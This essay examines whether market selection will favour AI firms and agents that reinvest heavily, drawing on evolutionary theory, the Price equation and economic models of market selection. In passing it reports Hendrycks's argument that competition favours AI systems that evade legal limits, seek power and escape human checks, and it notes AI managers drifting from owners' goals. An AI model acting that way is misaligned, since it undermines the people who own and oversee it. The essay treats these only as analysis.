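# Will markets select for reinvestment among AI firms and agents? The conditions selection needs

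## What it means for a market to select a reinvestment rate

A firm's reinvestment rate is the share of its return that it puts back into productive assets, such as machines, software or data centres, instead of paying it out to its owners or consuming it. Firms can choose very different rates. Other things equal, those that reinvest more grow faster and come to hold more of the economy's assets, so the economy as a whole reinvests more, even if no firm intends this. This is an example of selection, which is a change in the wealth-weighted mix of strategies that happens because some agents' assets grow faster than others' or because some firms fail.

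AI widens the scope of this old mechanism. AI systems may come to run firms, and software agents may come to hold and invest assets themselves. If these firms and agents reinvest at different rates for long enough, compound growth could determine which rate prevails, without anyone choosing it.

### Two firms

Suppose two firms each start with assets of 100 and earn 20% a year on their assets. Firm A reinvests all its earnings, while Firm B reinvests half and pays the rest to its owners, who spend it. A's assets therefore grow by 20% a year and B's by 10%.

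| Year | A's assets | B's assets | A's size relative to B | A's share of all assets | Wealth-weighted reinvestment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 619 | 259 | 2.4 | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 673 | 5.7 | 85% | 92.5% |
| 40 | 146,977 | 4,526 | 32.5 | 97% | 98.5% |

After twenty years, A is about 5.7 times as large as B and has a wealth share (the fraction of all productive assets that one agent holds) of about 85%. The average reinvestment rate, weighted by assets, has risen from 75% to about 92.5%, though neither firm changed its policy. B lost wealth share even though it grew to nearly seven times its original size and its owners took out 573 to spend.

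The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Let r be the return that both firms earn, and s₁ and s₂ their reinvestment rates. Over a short stretch of time firm i earns r on each unit of its assets Wᵢ and puts back the fraction sᵢ of that, so its assets grow at the rate sᵢ × r, and the logarithm of its assets climbs at the same steady pace. Subtracting one firm's logarithm from the other's gives

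d/dt ln(W₁/W₂) = (s₁ − s₂) × r

In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 a year. Divergence in the table is slower, at ln(1.20/1.10) or about 0.087 a year, because the firms there add their earnings only once a year. If they reinvested continuously, their ratio would reach about 7.4 after twenty years.

A narrow gap in reinvestment rates has the same effect, but more slowly. If one firm reinvests 60% and its rival 50%, again at a return of 20%, the first grows 2 percentage points a year faster and takes about 35 years to double its size relative to the rival. Because the return r multiplies the gap, the same change in relative size takes fewer years in an economy with higher returns, so the extent of selection depends on accumulated growth rather than elapsed time.

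With many firms, a firm's share rises when its rate is above the wealth-weighted average and falls when it is below, and the average climbs at r times the wealth-weighted variance of the rates. The process is therefore slow both when heavy reinvestors are rare and when they own nearly everything. If firms of A's type had started with 1% of all assets instead of half, they would have taken about 53 years to reach half. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove a related result in a model of evolving populations that they apply to AI agents. If inherited behaviour stays fixed, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when individuals who behave optimally are rare at the start.

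The rule depends on assumptions that do not hold in real economies, including that both firms earn the same return. If their returns differ, the log of the ratio grows at s₁r₁ − s₂r₂, and B, still paying out half, would outgrow A as soon as it earned more than 40%. The market selects for growth, so a high reinvestment rate spreads only to the extent that it goes along with growth. The rule also assumes that the return is certain and the same at every size, whereas a firm that reinvests everything in one line of business may run out of good projects or be ruined by a shock. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage whose members all take the same action dies out once the environment favours the other action, and the fastest-growing lineage splits its members between the two in proportion to the odds that each will be favoured. A firm's survival can therefore depend on what it invests in, which its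 reinvestment rate does not measure.

The example also leaves out new firms, which bring outside capital and their own policies, and share sales, which let existing firms grow by more than their retained earnings allow. B's owners might invest their dividends in new firms, and then B's low reinvestment rate would be a poor guide to how fast their wealth grows. Finally, the example assumes that both strategies stay fixed for the whole period and that the owners keep everything that accumulates. Much of the disagreement about AI firms is about these two assumptions.

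### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a standard account of what a process like this requires. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, as Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

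For firms, variation means differences in reinvestment rates. Fitness is the factor by which a firm's assets grow in a year, which is 1.2 for A and 1.1 for B. Heritability corresponds to persistence, which is how much a strategy stays the same over time and from a firm or model to its successors.

Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so the correlation between parent and offspring could be genetic or cultural. He also argued that selection does not need scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. This is the closest biological parallel to A and B, since neither firm took anything from its rival or came near to failing.

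Lewontin's list refers to offspring, but a firm can grow for a century without having any. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls the list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory and offers two reformulations of it. Other writers have dropped reproduction altogether. Bourrat, in *From Survivors to Replicators*, uses simulated populations to argue that natural selection can occur without heredity or reproduction. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, replaces heredity with memory, the condition that the current state must last about as long as recent states did. A firm whose dividend policy stays similar from one year to the next seems to have the kind of continuity that selection needs, even if it has no offspring.

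For a population of two types under weak selection, Arthur gives the standard equation, in which the share p of the fitter type grows at a rate of p(1 − p) times its fitness advantage. A's wealth share follows the same equation, with (s₁ − s₂) × r as the advantage.

### The Price equation

Strategies rarely stay fixed, and when they vary over time, Lewontin's list gives no way to measure how much of a change is due to selection. The evolutionary theorist George Price supplied one. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published posthumously, defines selection as a process that changes the amounts of things in a way non-randomly related to some property of those things. In his example, someone pours more out of flasks holding strong solutions than out of flasks holding weak ones. The definition does not require births or deaths, and Price counted the rise and fall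 of firms as a case of selection. Here the amount is a firm's assets and the property is its reinvestment rate.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation in a few steps, which go through unchanged for firms. Let qᵢ be firm i's wealth share at the start of a year, zᵢ its reinvestment rate, wᵢ the factor by which its assets grow, and w̄ the average of those factors weighted by wealth. Its share at the end of the year is qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄, and its rate by then may be a new one, zᵢ′. The change in the average rate is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ splits it in two:

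Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum holds every firm's policy constant and lets only the shares move. The second takes the new shares and lets only the policies move. Written in statistical form and multiplied through by w̄, this becomes

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The selection term is the covariance between growth and reinvestment rate. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the reinvestment rate within each firm, weighted by how much the firm grew.

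In the first year of the example the firms don't change their policies, so the second term is zero. Dividing the covariance of 0.0125 by the average growth factor of 1.15 gives a rise of about 1.1 percentage points, from 75% to 76.1%.

If A's managers, or the AI system that runs it, let A's reinvestment rate slip by 2.1 points during that year, the transmission term comes to about −1.1 points and the average doesn't change. Goal drift, an AI system's gradual departure from the objective its owners set, would also enter the transmission term if it affected how much the system reinvests. Genetic drift, by contrast, means chance changes in shares, so a lucky year for heavy reinvestors would show up in the covariance term. The two terms often oppose each other in biology as well. Frank's previous paper in the same series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of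 selection* (2011), describes traits that selection improves while transmission degrades them, until the two forces balance. In the example, selection weakens as A gains share and the variance shrinks, so by year twenty a slide of 0.6 points a year would be enough to stop the average from rising.

Imitation, in which one agent adopts another's strategy without that agent's assets changing hands, also belongs to the second term. Suppose that at the end of the first year B copies A and begins to reinvest everything. The average jumps from 75% to 100%, and selection accounts for 1.1 of those 25 points. Someone who looked only at the average might well credit selection with nearly all of the increase. The split depends on the choice of unit. Someone who counted copies of a policy instead of the assets behind it could treat B's switch as selection, because A's policy had successfully reproduced.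 The unit here has to be assets because the question is who ends up owning what.

Selection one level down, within the firm, can be hidden in the transmission term. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies the equation to organisations, with one term for selection between groups and the other for changes within them. A firm's reinvestment rate may rise because the divisions that reinvest more grow faster than the rest, even though no division changed its policy.

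Critics have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical equivalence, but answers that an equivalence can still reveal what matters in a process. He also concedes that in its most abstract form the equation does not contain enough information to follow change through many rounds of selection. Any forecast about AI firms over decades therefore needs a further assumption about how the transmission term will behave. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows how badly a forecast can go wrong without one. In its model, AI systems design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Every successor in a line can be less fit than its parent, and average fitness need not rise.

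### Sorting and cumulative selection

In the example, full reinvestment was there at the start, and the market only gave it more weight. This is sorting, meaning selection among strategies already present, with no new variants or reproduction. Cumulative selection repeats rounds of variation, copying and selection, and it can build complex traits that nobody had at the outset.

Cumulative selection is far more powerful than single-step selection. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, whereas keeping each correct letter as it turns up takes about ten minutes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, draw a similar distinction between subset selection, which removes some members of a population (bankruptcy is their main example), and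 generative selection, in which imperfect copying supplies new variation. Subset selection uses up the variation it depends on and then stops. In the two-firm case B survives, but selection still runs down as the variation is used up.

Writers use "selection" in different ways. Vrba and Gould, in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), use "sorting" for the fact that some entities do better than others and reserve "selection" for a cause of that difference. The distinction is useful even without their terms. If heavy reinvestors grew fastest, that may be because they had the best projects, which led them both to grow and to retain their earnings.

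Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that corporations do not meet the demanding conditions for cumulative selection, and that bankruptcy amounts to "a once-off winnowing". A commenter replied that one step of selection can be enough. If a single self-replicating machine loses the circuit that stops it copying, the commenter argued, its descendants can overrun everything without evolving any new structure.

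A reinvestment rate is a single number, and an agent can hold it at 100% without any elaborate machinery, so sorting is enough to raise the average. But in the mutation-free case that Harris reviews, a population ends up concentrated on the fittest type it contained at the beginning. If the highest initial rate among firms is 60%, sorting alone will raise the average to 60% and no further.

### The conditions to test

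The prediction that a market will select the reinvestment rate of AI firms and agents depends on four conditions. Rates must vary, since otherwise the covariance is zero. Strategies must persist, both within a firm and from a firm or model to its successors, or the transmission term can outweigh the selection term. Growth must continue through enough doublings for differences in rates to produce differences in ownership. Ownership must also last, so that the residual claimant (whoever has the right to the income left after all costs) keeps the accumulated assets despite taxes, seizure and heirs who would rather spend.

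Some writers expect these conditions to hold and the firms that reinvest most to come to own the economy. Others accept that markets sort firms but deny that firms evolve. Still others think that foresight and imitation will leave little variation for selection to act on, or that a fast takeoff, in which advanced AI sharply accelerates technical progress and growth, will end the competition before selection has had time to work.

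## The case that the heaviest reinvestors will own the economy

Economists had a version of this argument, the market selection hypothesis, long before anyone applied it to AI. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) traces it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear. Friedman added in 1953 that a business which behaves as though it maximised its returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while one that doesn't will lose resources unless outsiders keep supplying them. Economists have mostly used the hypothesis to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, but it is also a claim about reinvestment, because a profitable firm outgrows its rivals only if it uses the profits to grow.

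Alchian, more cautious than Friedman, thought that a firm only had to do better than its rivals to survive, so survival doesn't show that a firm is doing as well as it could. In 1964 Sidney Winter set out the conditions that Friedman's claim requires. Profitable firms must expand, and they must keep the routines that made them profitable. If they pay out all their profits, their routines never spread, and if they change their routines as they grow, some other practice spreads instead. In the Price equation, the first condition makes the selection term positive and the second keeps the transmission term small.

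### Patience and growth

A firm's reinvestment rate depends partly on how soon its owners want to spend. In Robert Becker's 1980 model, households differ in how heavily they discount the future, and in the long run the most patient household owns all the capital.

The reason lies in how an owner decides what to save. Let ρ be the rate at which she discounts future consumption, r the return on her assets, and γ a measure of how much she dislikes uneven consumption over time. Saving a unit instead of spending it earns r but costs her ρ in impatience, so she arranges her spending so that the value she puts on an extra unit falls at the rate r − ρ. That value falls γ times as fast as her consumption grows, which gives

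growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/γ

If she lives entirely off assets with a steady return, her wealth grows at the same rate, and her reinvestment rate is that growth rate divided by r.

Becker's result follows when the economy isn't growing. Households accumulate capital as long as the return is above the lowest discount rate, and the extra capital pushes the return down until the two are equal. At that return, every less patient household prefers to spend more than its income, so it runs its assets down to zero and then lives on its wages.

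Growth complicates the comparison between, for example, a patient owner (ρ = 1%, γ = 3), who discounts the future lightly but wants steady consumption, and a flexible owner (ρ = 2%, γ = 1), who discounts the future more heavily but is more willing to delay consumption for a large reward.

| Return on assets | Patient owner reinvests | Patient owner's wealth grows | Flexible owner reinvests | Flexible owner's wealth grows |
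|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 27% | 1.3% | 60% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 6.3% | 90% | 18% |

The patient owner gains share only when the return is below 2.5%. At higher returns she expects to be much richer later, so she spends more now to smooth her consumption.

Hongjun Yan's survival index (2008) expresses this as a single number for each owner, ρ + γg, where g is the economy's long-run growth rate. It is the return at which that owner's consumption would grow as fast as the economy. If one owner holds nearly everything, the market return settles at her index, and anyone who needs a higher return to keep up falls behind. The owner with the lowest index therefore ends up with everything. The patient owner has the lower index when there is no growth, at 1% against the flexible owner's 2%, but with growth of 3% a year her index is 10% against 5%, so the flexible owner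 wins.

Muraviev (2012), *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, extends Yan's model to investors who learn about the economy's growth rate and who judge their consumption against a standard of living that rises with the economy. As in Yan's model, a single investor survives in the long run, and in a growing economy it is the one who is effectively less risk-averse (γ measures aversion to both risk and uneven consumption). Interest rates then approach the level they would have if the survivor were the only investor. Selection in this model therefore determines the economy's long-run return as well as who owns the economy.

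This gives a reason to expect some AI agents to outgrow human owners. People get less out of each extra unit of consumption, so their γ is well above zero. An AI agent with a goal that is linear in resources, such as making as many of something as possible, has a γ of zero. It would reinvest everything as long as the return exceeded its discount rate. Its index wouldn't rise with growth, so its advantage over human owners would be larger the faster the economy grew. This depends on someone building such an agent, or training producing one by accident, and on the agent being allowed to hold assets itself.

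### Accurate beliefs

Thrift isn't enough if an investor misjudges where to put the money. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 2006 that investors' survival depends on their discount factors and the accuracy of their beliefs, if the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds and markets are complete. Markets are complete when people can trade a security on every possible outcome.

Suppose two investors put all their wealth each year into two securities, one that pays if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays if it lands tails. The first splits her money evenly, and the second wrongly thinks heads is more likely and puts 60% on it. After heads, the first investor's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6, and after tails by 0.5/0.4. On average the logarithm of the ratio rises by about 0.02 a year, so the second investor falls behind by about 2% a year. At a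 return of 20%, an investor who reinvested 50% of earnings would fall behind a rival who reinvested 60% about as fast.

AI agents that invest will have to learn the odds as they go. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of models of the world and shifts weight towards those that fit the evidence. A no-regret learner assumes nothing about how the world works and adjusts its portfolio so that its average regret goes to zero. An agent's regret is how far its log wealth falls short of what the best fixed portfolio in hindsight would have given it. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos prove that an agent survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's.

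Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee survival. A Bayesian whose initial set of models includes the true one has constant expected regret, while a good no-regret learner's regret may grow with the logarithm of time. That growth would eventually drive the no-regret learner out, though it can take a very long time. If the gap in regret grows as half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, the no-regret learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to a tenth after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000.

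But the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time if the true model isn't in its initial set, and any no-regret learner then drives it out of the market. Small random errors in updating have the same effect. Easley and colleagues propose two hybrids, one that always gives every model a little weight and one that switches to a no-regret rule when the Bayesian falls too far behind.

All these agents keep their wealth fully invested, so the results don't compare reinvestment rates directly. But a persistent mistake about the odds slows an agent's growth every year, just as paying dividends does.

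### Where the theorems break down

Easley and colleagues name complete markets as one of the main conditions for market selection, and real markets are incomplete. If no security lets two people bet on what they disagree about, the one who is wrong loses no money to the other. A mistake can even help, because someone who wrongly expects a crash may save more than her neighbours, and her share of wealth will rise if the crash never comes. Selection then favours high savers, but it no longer removes people with bad judgement.

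Limits on borrowing also protect impatient households. Becker assumed that households can't borrow against future wages, which is why his impatient households go on consuming. Without the limit, they would run up debts until nearly all their wages went to the patient household. If wages are also uncertain, people who can't borrow in a bad year keep some savings as a buffer, so capital doesn't all end up with the most patient. This protection depends on wages, so it would weaken if AI took over most paid work.

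### Firms that pay out and firms that hold on

Unlike the households in these models, firms can go bankrupt, and Dutta and Radner show that this can reverse Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random around an average. The entrepreneur decides how much to pay out and, within limits, how much risk to take. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. They define profit as the expected discounted value of the firm's payouts. If profit meant the value of earnings instead, the best policy would be never to pay anything out, and investors would get nothing.

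A profit-maximising entrepreneur picks a target level of capital. Below the target the firm pays out nothing, and above it the firm pays out the whole excess at once. The target is finite because returns decrease with size, so beyond some point a unit of capital is worth less kept in the firm than paid out. Since capital never rises above the target, a long enough run of losses can always wipe the firm out. Each time capital returns to the target, there is some chance that it will hit zero before returning again, so the firm is certain to fail eventually. The expected time to failure is finite, however much capital the firm started with.

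Firms with other policies can survive for ever. If a firm with capital y earns m a year on average with variance s, and pays out a constant w that is less than m, its probability of never failing is 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s). For example, a firm with capital of 100 and average earnings of 10, with a standard deviation of 20, has about a 39% chance of surviving for ever if it pays out 9 a year. The chance is about 92% if it pays out 5, and over 99% if it pays out nothing.

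Dutta and Radner argue that a firm can attract investors without maximising profits if it is productive enough. The least productive firm that gets funded sets the return investors require, so entrepreneurs at more productive firms can match that return and keep the surplus in the firm. When new firms enter in every period, the number of potentially immortal firms keeps growing while the number of profit maximisers levels off, so in the long run almost no surviving firms maximise profits.

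This is the closest thing to a theorem that firms which retain their earnings will come to own the economy, but it supports a weaker claim. A buffer against losses helps these firms survive, and that buffer could be idle cash instead of productive investment. The policy most likely to keep a firm alive is to pay out nothing and choose the projects with the best ratio of average earnings to variance, so the typical survivor may hoard cautiously instead of building rapidly. The theorem is also about the number of firms, not their share of assets. Dutta and Radner cite a related model of product competition, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate in number while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth. The 1999 model also leaves out takeovers, which could limit how much a manager can hoard.

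Firms with market power can also win without maximising profits. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* describes "spiteful" behaviour, in which a firm sacrifices some profit and lowers its own chances of survival but hurts its profit-maximising rivals more. Building more capacity than the market needs could work this way, although it would also use up the firm's own returns.

### Firms that can copy themselves

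AI strengthens the case for selection mainly because it could remove the obstacles that have weakened selection among human firms. Hendrycks (2023) makes the broadest version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because different users want different things from them. They will resemble their predecessors because developers reuse code, data and training methods even when building a system from scratch. Some designs will spread faster than others.

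In his account, competition pushes companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and often better. They drop their checks on it as months pass without a mistake, and later give it vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back fall behind. Systems with weaker constraints tend to do better because they have more options. For example, an AI instructed only to avoid getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding one can, plus any illegal actions it can get away with. Selection could also act faster on AI than on living things, because developers could produce many generations of AI in the time of one human generation.

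Hendrycks's argument is about selfish behaviour and only partly applies to reinvestment. He measures an AI's success by how widely it spreads, and much of that spread comes from customers adopting it and competitors imitating it. Customers have little reason to care whether a provider reinvests its profits or pays them out. His argument applies more directly to AI agents that gather resources for themselves, because he expects power-seeking to help an agent achieve its goals and so become more widely used. He also accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

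Patel (2025) makes an argument more specific to firms. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company in which AI does all the work, including the management. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market. Gwern's answer is that companies do vary and undergo selection, but "corporations cannot replicate themselves", because they are made of people rather than easily copied parts. They may not even replicate themselves over time, which would explain why successful companies become rigid with age. Yudkowsky's doubts about corporate evolution also start from how poorly companies replicate.

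A firm made of software wouldn't have this problem. Patel points out that it could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, including their skills and tacit knowledge. An investor could give a hundred copies of a gifted AI founder $100 million each to start a hundred companies. Copies could also pass what they learn back to a central system, which might keep a large firm working to one plan.

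Copying would help heavy reinvestors by making their strategies persist, since a copied manager would keep the original's reinvestment policy. It would also slow the fall in returns as firms grow. A human firm that reinvests everything soon has trouble hiring and supervising enough good people, whereas Patel expects an AI firm to spend its capital on computing power and use that to run copies of its best staff. Returns would still fall if the copies crowded into the same markets or if computing power became scarce.

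Dutta and Radner found one case where Friedman's conclusion holds, which is when the most productive firm can be replicated instantly and without limit. Investors then have no reason to fund any firm that doesn't maximise profits. Copyable firms would come much closer to that case than human firms do, so copying might strengthen investors' power to demand payouts. But investors could put those payouts into further copies of the same firm, and then their reinvestment rate would matter rather than the firm's.

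Patel is only 25% confident in his picture. He also doubts that one giant firm would necessarily absorb the economy, because internal planning needs the outside check of profits and losses, and a firm that grows too large may lose touch with that check. He expects a worse conflict of interest between AI managers, who know nearly everything about the firm, and shareholders, who know almost nothing. That conflict could raise reinvestment, if managers prefer a bigger firm to a bigger dividend, or break the link between the firm's growth and its owners' wealth.

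### Why long-lived institutions don't already save more

If patient owners eventually hold most of the wealth, some should have done so by now. Churches, cities and universities can outlive any person, and saving should have made them enormous. The economist Robin Hanson raises this puzzle in his Overcoming Bias post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. He notes that financial returns have long been well above economic growth, so an institution with a long view could buy influence over the future cheaply. If returns stayed two percentage points above growth, a fund that started with a millionth of the world's wealth and reinvested everything would in principle own all of it in about 690 years, which is less than the age of some universities.

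Hanson offers three explanations. One is that genes still control culture. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so a parent's genes do best if the parent values the child's consumption at about half of their own. That implies a discount of a factor of two per generation, or 2% to 3% a year, which Hanson thinks roughly matches actual financial returns. A commenter on the post objected that ageing explains most of this more simply, because people have little reason to save for a self who will be old or dead.

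Hanson's second explanation is that people are bad at long-term plans. Institutions learned to distrust such plans and to avoid building up assets that their own members could steal or waste. They put their effort into converting others, raising children, gaining prestige and fighting wars, because the people acting for them find it harder to mismanage or steal such gains. His evidence includes the poor record of very large projects. About 8% of global production goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, and most of these run late, cost more than planned and lose money on balance.

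The third explanation is that cultures learn slowly and haven't yet found a reliable general way to hold assets and carry out plans over centuries. They have managed it only in particular areas, such as religious teaching. Hanson leans towards this view, which implies that the lack of long-term savers is temporary.

AI affects each of these differently. An AI agent has no genes to share with its offspring and needn't age, so neither the genetic discount nor the commenter's version would apply, although the agent might inherit human impatience from its owners or training. If the trouble is that human trustees steal and make mistakes, a copyable manager that reliably followed its instructions could fix it, but an AI that drifted from its instructions would be an unfaithful trustee too. If the trouble is that nobody yet knows how to run a fund for centuries, cheap AI management would let people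 try many more designs. None of this protects a fund from governments and heirs, who have also helped break up old fortunes.

Hanson expects the gap to close. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that our descendants will take much longer views and attend more directly to the limits that competition sets on their plans. He observes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last a year but is less likely to stay profitable for decades. Similarly, a nation that wants to prosper for a century has to compare its savings rate with those of its rivals, though it could ignore that rate if it only had to get through a two-year pandemic. He gives no date for the change. If institutions learn as slowly as his preferred explanation implies, heavy savers could take centuries to appear unless AI speeds up the learning.

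## The case that firms are sorted but do not evolve

Several writers accept that competition enlarges some firms and removes others, but think the comparison with evolution ends there. Some doubt that competition among firms can build anything new. Others doubt that anyone can use it to predict how firms will behave, because firms make decisions.

### What an evolution requires

Yudkowsky wrote *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* in answer to Perry Metzger, who had claimed that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics always produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky asks how much pressure they produce. The covariance in the Price equation can be tiny even among things that compete, copy themselves and die. He lists seven properties that together give enough selection to build complex adaptations:

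1. Entities replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. The characteristics and the rates of reproduction stay correlated.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics accurately, over many generations.
6. New individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many iterations.

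Yudkowsky's conditions for evolution include all three of Lewontin's principles and add accurate copying, turnover and time. Biology shows why these matter. A gene that gives a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and needs about 768 generations to do it. After that, another gene that depends on the first can arise. DNA can support a long series of such changes because it picks up only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.

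Firms copy themselves much less accurately than organisms do. A corporation's character comes largely from its leading people, and, as Yudkowsky writes, "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most, because the effects of earlier selection are lost. Yudkowsky adds that even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have had time for at most ten generations so far.

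A simple model shows where such a cap comes from. Suppose each round of selection raises the average of some trait by one unit, and the next generation inherits 80% of the total gain so far. The gain approaches four units, the point at which each generation loses as much as selection adds. The limit is one unit if offspring inherit half the gain, and 99 units if they inherit 99%.

The same leak can limit a firm that has no offspring. Of the two firms from earlier, A reinvests everything, B reinvests half, and both earn 20%. Suppose changes of management close a fifth of the gap between their reinvestment rates each year. A then gains about 10% on B in the first year, 8% in the second and 6.4% in the third. These gains add up to a finite total, so A never gets beyond about 1.65 times B's size, or 62% of the assets. If both firms kept their policies fixed, A would keep pulling ahead.

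### Copiers that run out of room

Selection needs new generations of firms, and the passage of time alone doesn't supply them. Yudkowsky describes the number of generations as "an integral over the fraction of the population that consists of newly created individuals". If new firms make up 2% of an industry each year, one generation takes fifty years, whatever the ages of the individual firms.

By this measure, even very fast copiers may go through few generations. Yudkowsky's example is a molecular machine that copies itself with digital accuracy. If each machine contains a billion atoms, the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms are enough for 10⁴¹ machines. A single machine's descendants would reach that number after about 136 doublings. Each doubling adds only ln 2, or about 0.69, to the integral, so the total is about 94 generations, far short of the 768 that one useful gene needs. Converting every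 atom in the visible universe would raise the number of doublings only to about 236.

Once the machines have used up the Earth's material, none can copy itself unless others break down and free theirs. If the machines are sturdy, Yudkowsky writes, less than one generation might pass before the Sun dies.

Accurate copying also removes the variation that selection needs. Yudkowsky mentions a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt each machine's instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. Copying errors would then almost never produce a working variant. Some faults might still pass from parent to offspring outside the instructions, and he imagines one that cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. Machines with that fault would need about 3,000 years of uninterrupted copying to double their numbers relative to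 the rest, but the 136 doublings would take 38 hours.

An AI firm that could copy itself would solve the problem of inaccurate inheritance, but its owner could lock the reinvestment policy of every copy, and then no variation would arise within that line of firms. The market could still sort one owner's line from another's. Sorting also requires much less economic growth than cumulative selection does. If full reinvestors start with 1% of all assets and everyone else reinvests half of their returns, the full reinvestors will hold half of all assets once the economy has grown about 196-fold, or fewer than eight doublings, whatever the rate of return.

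### A handful of bits

Yudkowsky agrees that incompetent corporations fail and that the survivors are more competent as a result, but he compares this to the stars in the night sky. A star that goes nova soon after forming is less likely to be there when someone looks up, so the visible stars tend to be long-lived. Nobody expects later stars to inherit their longevity or to develop intricate parts that help them burn longer.

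Yudkowsky measures selection in bits. A test that half the candidates pass supplies one bit, and each further halving supplies another. If 31 out of every 32 new firms went bankrupt, survival would supply five bits. A feature that takes 100 bits to specify would appear about once in 10³⁰ random candidates, and he thinks the complex features of corporations take hundreds of bits. On his account, people must therefore have designed these features, and bankruptcy then adds a few bits by removing some of the designs.

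### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose had attacked the comparison between firms and organisms in 1952, for a different reason. One of her targets was *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950), which described the economy as an "adoptive mechanism" that selects among the things firms try, so economists need not assume that anyone foresees the outcome. Alchian gave the example of plants, which grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that get more sunlight grow faster, not because the plants want it. He matched heredity with imitation, mutation with innovation, and natural selection with positive profits.

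Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that Penrose held that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. In her view, biological analogies for firms failed this test because the people who run firms have motives and make plans. An economist who calls an innovation a chance mutation leaves out what the innovator was trying to do.

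Gojon (2023) describes a further objection from Penrose, that if economists could tell which firms would survive, they would in effect know how to make a profit. Alchian answered in 1953 that the biological analogy was only an illustration, and that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case.

Penrose's point means that we can't infer a firm's conduct on reinvestment from its survival. If most large firms in 2060 reinvest nearly everything, selection may have favoured firms that always did so, or their managers may have seen what competition would require and raised their rates. We also can't make reliable forecasts from survival, because B's managers can do the same calculations as anyone else and change their policy. Alchian's reply holds for the arithmetic, because A outgrows B whatever A's managers intend. But the arithmetic predicts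 who will own what only as long as the policies last, which depends on managers' decisions.

Penrose's objection is weaker if it means that selection can't act on things that choose. In Becker's model, every household plans its spending deliberately, and the most patient one still ends up with all the capital. The households' choices follow from their preferences, and the market sorts households by those preferences. Penrose thought that firms had a built-in tendency to grow, which she attributed to the search for profits. Late in life, according to Levallois, she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion of evolutionary explanations and no longer took human deliberation for granted.

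She also had a political worry. Biological language, she wrote, surrounds the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. Her footnote quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to a prize rose that blooms only because the gardener sacrifices the early buds around it. The same worry applies to the prediction that the heaviest reinvestors will own the economy. It can sound like a law of nature, but it depends on tax and ownership rules that governments can change.

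### Selection by breeders

Two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, have made a related objection to Hendrycks, who expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they accept that the development of AI meets Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, Boudry (2025) agrees that different companies' models vary, that models form lines of descent such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that the market drops the unsuccessful ones ("So far we agree").

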